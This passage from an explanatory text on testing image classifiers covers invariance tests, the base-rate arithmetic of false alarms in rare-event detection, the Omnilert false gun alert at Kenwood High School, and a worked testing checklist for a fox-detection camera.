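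Optimised images and heatmaps are useful for deciding what to test, despite their limits as explanations. For example, the optimised dumbbells with arms attached are a good reason to test the classifier on photographs of a dumbbell without an arm and an arm without a dumbbell. The results will show whether it relies on the arm. Patterns in heatmaps also need testing, because they can come from the method used to make the heatmap. On CIFAR-10, the pixels that Carter and colleagues selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge because of the way their search broke ties.

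In 2020 Kai Xiao and colleagues tested invariance directly by moving objects from ImageNet photographs onto different backgrounds. Classifiers mislabelled up to 87.5% of the objects they could otherwise label when the researchers used the most misleading background they could find for each one. This is a worst case, so it gives little indication of how often an ordinary background misleads a classifier.

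In 2024 Qizhou Wang and colleagues avoided pasting by comparing photographs of animals in usual and unusual places, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models were noticeably less accurate in the unusual places. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy, but the comparison was biased against CLIP because the researchers had chosen the places by looking at where it did badly. The result still shows that training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures doesn't remove the problem.

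### When the flagged thing is rare

A filter can pass every test above and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert. Suppose a gun detector examines short video clips, one in a million of which shows a real gun, and it flags 99% of the clips with guns and 0.01% of those without. These figures are assumptions and don't describe an actual product.

In a million clips, the detector will flag the one with a gun (0.99 on average) and about 100 without. The share of alerts that are real is

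P(gun | alert) = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r)) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

where r is the share of clips with a gun, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Perfect detection would hardly change the result. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in a million would raise the share to about 50%.

On a test set in which half the clips show guns, 99.99% of the same detector's alerts would be right. The share of clips that show guns also affects what a confidence score means. If the detector's scores are calibrated on that balanced set, 90% of the clips scoring 90% show a gun, so that score is nine times as common among clips with guns as among clips without. In a stream with one gun per million clips, a clip with the same score has only about a nine in a million chance of showing a gun.

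The number of clips matters too. If 7,000 cameras each record a ten-second clip every ten seconds for ten hours a day, they produce about 25 million clips, and a false alarm rate of 0.01% would mean about 2,500 false alarms a day. A usable detector must do far better than the assumed one.

Showing that a detector rarely raises false alarms requires a lot of footage. If it raises none in n independent clips, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Establishing a rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 clips, and one in a million takes 3 million. Consecutive clips of the same empty corridor are nearly identical, so they count for much less. The detection rate is hard to measure because real examples are scarce. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that a detection system in one school district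 identified six real firearms. This is evidence that such systems can find guns, but even if the system missed none, six out of six is compatible with a detection rate as low as 61%.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software that searches the school's camera footage for guns flagged what he was holding, and police arrived 19 minutes later.

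The software comes from Omnilert, a company in Virginia. Matthews (2026) writes in *What is Omnilalert?* that the company's monitoring staff review any detection above a set threshold before passing it to the school district. The students' lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the detection and forwarded it.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two of the district's safety officials and a colleague from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

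The main source for what happened next is the complaint, summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. It alleges that eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer allegedly commented, "It's the Omnilert."

In a November 2025 report, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag itself, according to The Baltimore Banner. Allen was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflectiveness contributed. Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* quotes an Omnilert spokesman who had blamed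 the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it.

Near-miss tests could show which of these possible cues raises the score. Someone could film an empty hand in the same pose, and the bag in other poses, in the same evening light. If the empty hand also scores high, the bag is irrelevant. If only the shiny bag scores high, the detector needs more training pictures of foil packaging.

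The investigators also explained how a cancelled alert could bring the police. Fifteen people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened the link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. According to the report, zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the grounds. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to confirm this. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year.

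The report also gives some idea of how often the system is wrong. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. The Baltimore Banner puts the number of alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 in the thousands. Fewer than 1% of those alerts required notifying the police. If both figures apply to the same set of flagged objects, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts and fewer than four calls to the police.

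Matthews points out that the second figure doesn't show that more than 99% of alerts were false, as the lawsuit claims, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that were worth a closer look. An alert for a replica gun is arguably correct even if staff handle it without the police. Still, the figures look close to what the base-rate calculation predicts. With the assumed detector, a review that dismissed 96% of the false alarms and none of the real guns would raise the share of real alerts from 1% to about 20%, so most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

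The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias. All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. One reason The Baltimore Banner gives for the finding is that the software analyses only objects and ignores a person's race. That reason is not enough on its own, because a network can respond to skin tone in the pixels even if nobody designed it to. A direct test would be to compare false alarm rates for different people holding the same objects in the same places, which is another kind of invariance test.

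On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, lists allegations of unlawful stops and searches, inadequate procedures, and negligence by the company. The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The complaint, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), accuses officials of having had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district says it had a protocol and that the cancellation at 7:06 was part of it. The dispute is more likely to be about whether the protocol was adequate and whether people followed it.

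The district still uses Omnilert in all its schools and defends it as one layer of a broader approach to safety. Its 2025 statement quotes county councilman Julian Jones as saying officials had shown him examples of the system helping to prevent bad outcomes, but it doesn't describe the examples. Omnilert had earlier maintained that the system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that after the lawsuit, the company apologised to the students and stressed that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled.

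The opposite error is also the subject of a lawsuit. According to WTVF, a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's handgun before he fired. No court has established this claim. Lowering the threshold catches more guns but also produces more alerts like the one at Kenwood.

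The false alarm at Kenwood was the model's error, and Omnilert's reviewers failed to catch it. The district's reviewers caught it within two minutes, but armed officers still responded because the procedure allowed a cancelled alert to be passed on as if it were live. A better model would have made the incident less likely, but any detector for something so rare will raise false alarms, so cancellations need to reach everyone who receives the alerts. The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and making dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. These measures would have addressed what went wrong after 7:06, but they would not show whether the software recognises guns.

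### A worked checklist for a fox alarm

Suppose a poultry farmer installs a camera system that scores every ten-second clip for "fox". If the score is 95% or higher, the system sends the clip to the farmer and two neighbours. The figures in this example are invented.

1. Define the target and the cost of each error. A fox inside the fence counts, and a fox in the next field does not. A missed fox may cost twenty hens, while a false alarm costs three people some sleep.

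2. Remove the fox. The farmer takes 200 clips in which a fox scored above 95% and pairs each with a clip of the same yard a few minutes later, after the fox has gone. In 170 pairs the score falls below 10%. In the other 30 it stays above 95%, and all 30 show the yard at dusk with the hen-house hatch open.

3. Test the suspected cue on new footage. Heatmaps for the 30 clips mostly mark the hatch. The farmer records 300 fox-free clips at dusk with the hatch open and 300 with it shut. The filter flags 45 of the first group and 1 of the second, so the open hatch does raise the score. The supplier retrains the filter with fox-free clips of the open hatch, and the farmer repeats step 2 with clips that were not used in the retraining.

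4. Keep the fox and change the conditions. The retrained filter flags 92% of fox clips on dry nights but only 60% in snow. An average over the whole year would have hidden this, because it rarely snows there. The farmer goes back to checking the yard in person on snowy nights.

5. Try the local look-alikes. Clips of the neighbours' terrier and the farm's brown hens score low, but the filter flags 20% of the clips of the farm's ginger cat. More pictures of that cat go into the next round of training.

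6. Run the filter for a month without sending alerts. Someone checks every clip in which anything moved, including those the filter ignored. Foxes appear in 15 clips, from three visits. The filter flags 12 of these and 48 others, so one alert in five is real. At a threshold of 99%, it would flag 10 fox clips and 10 others, which makes half the alerts real but misses one of the three visits entirely. The farmer keeps the threshold at 95%, knowing that three visits are too few to estimate the detection rate with any precision.

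7. Rehearse a false alarm. The farmer sends a test alert, cancels it a minute later, and phones both neighbours after ten minutes to ask what they think is happening. One still has the enlarged picture open and is looking for a torch. The supplier changes the app so that a cancellation covers the picture, and the message now reads "possible fox, about 1 in 5 are real" where it used to show "fox, 97%".

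8. Repeat the tests whenever the camera, the yard or the software changes. Every false alarm goes into a folder, which supplies the look-alikes for the next round.
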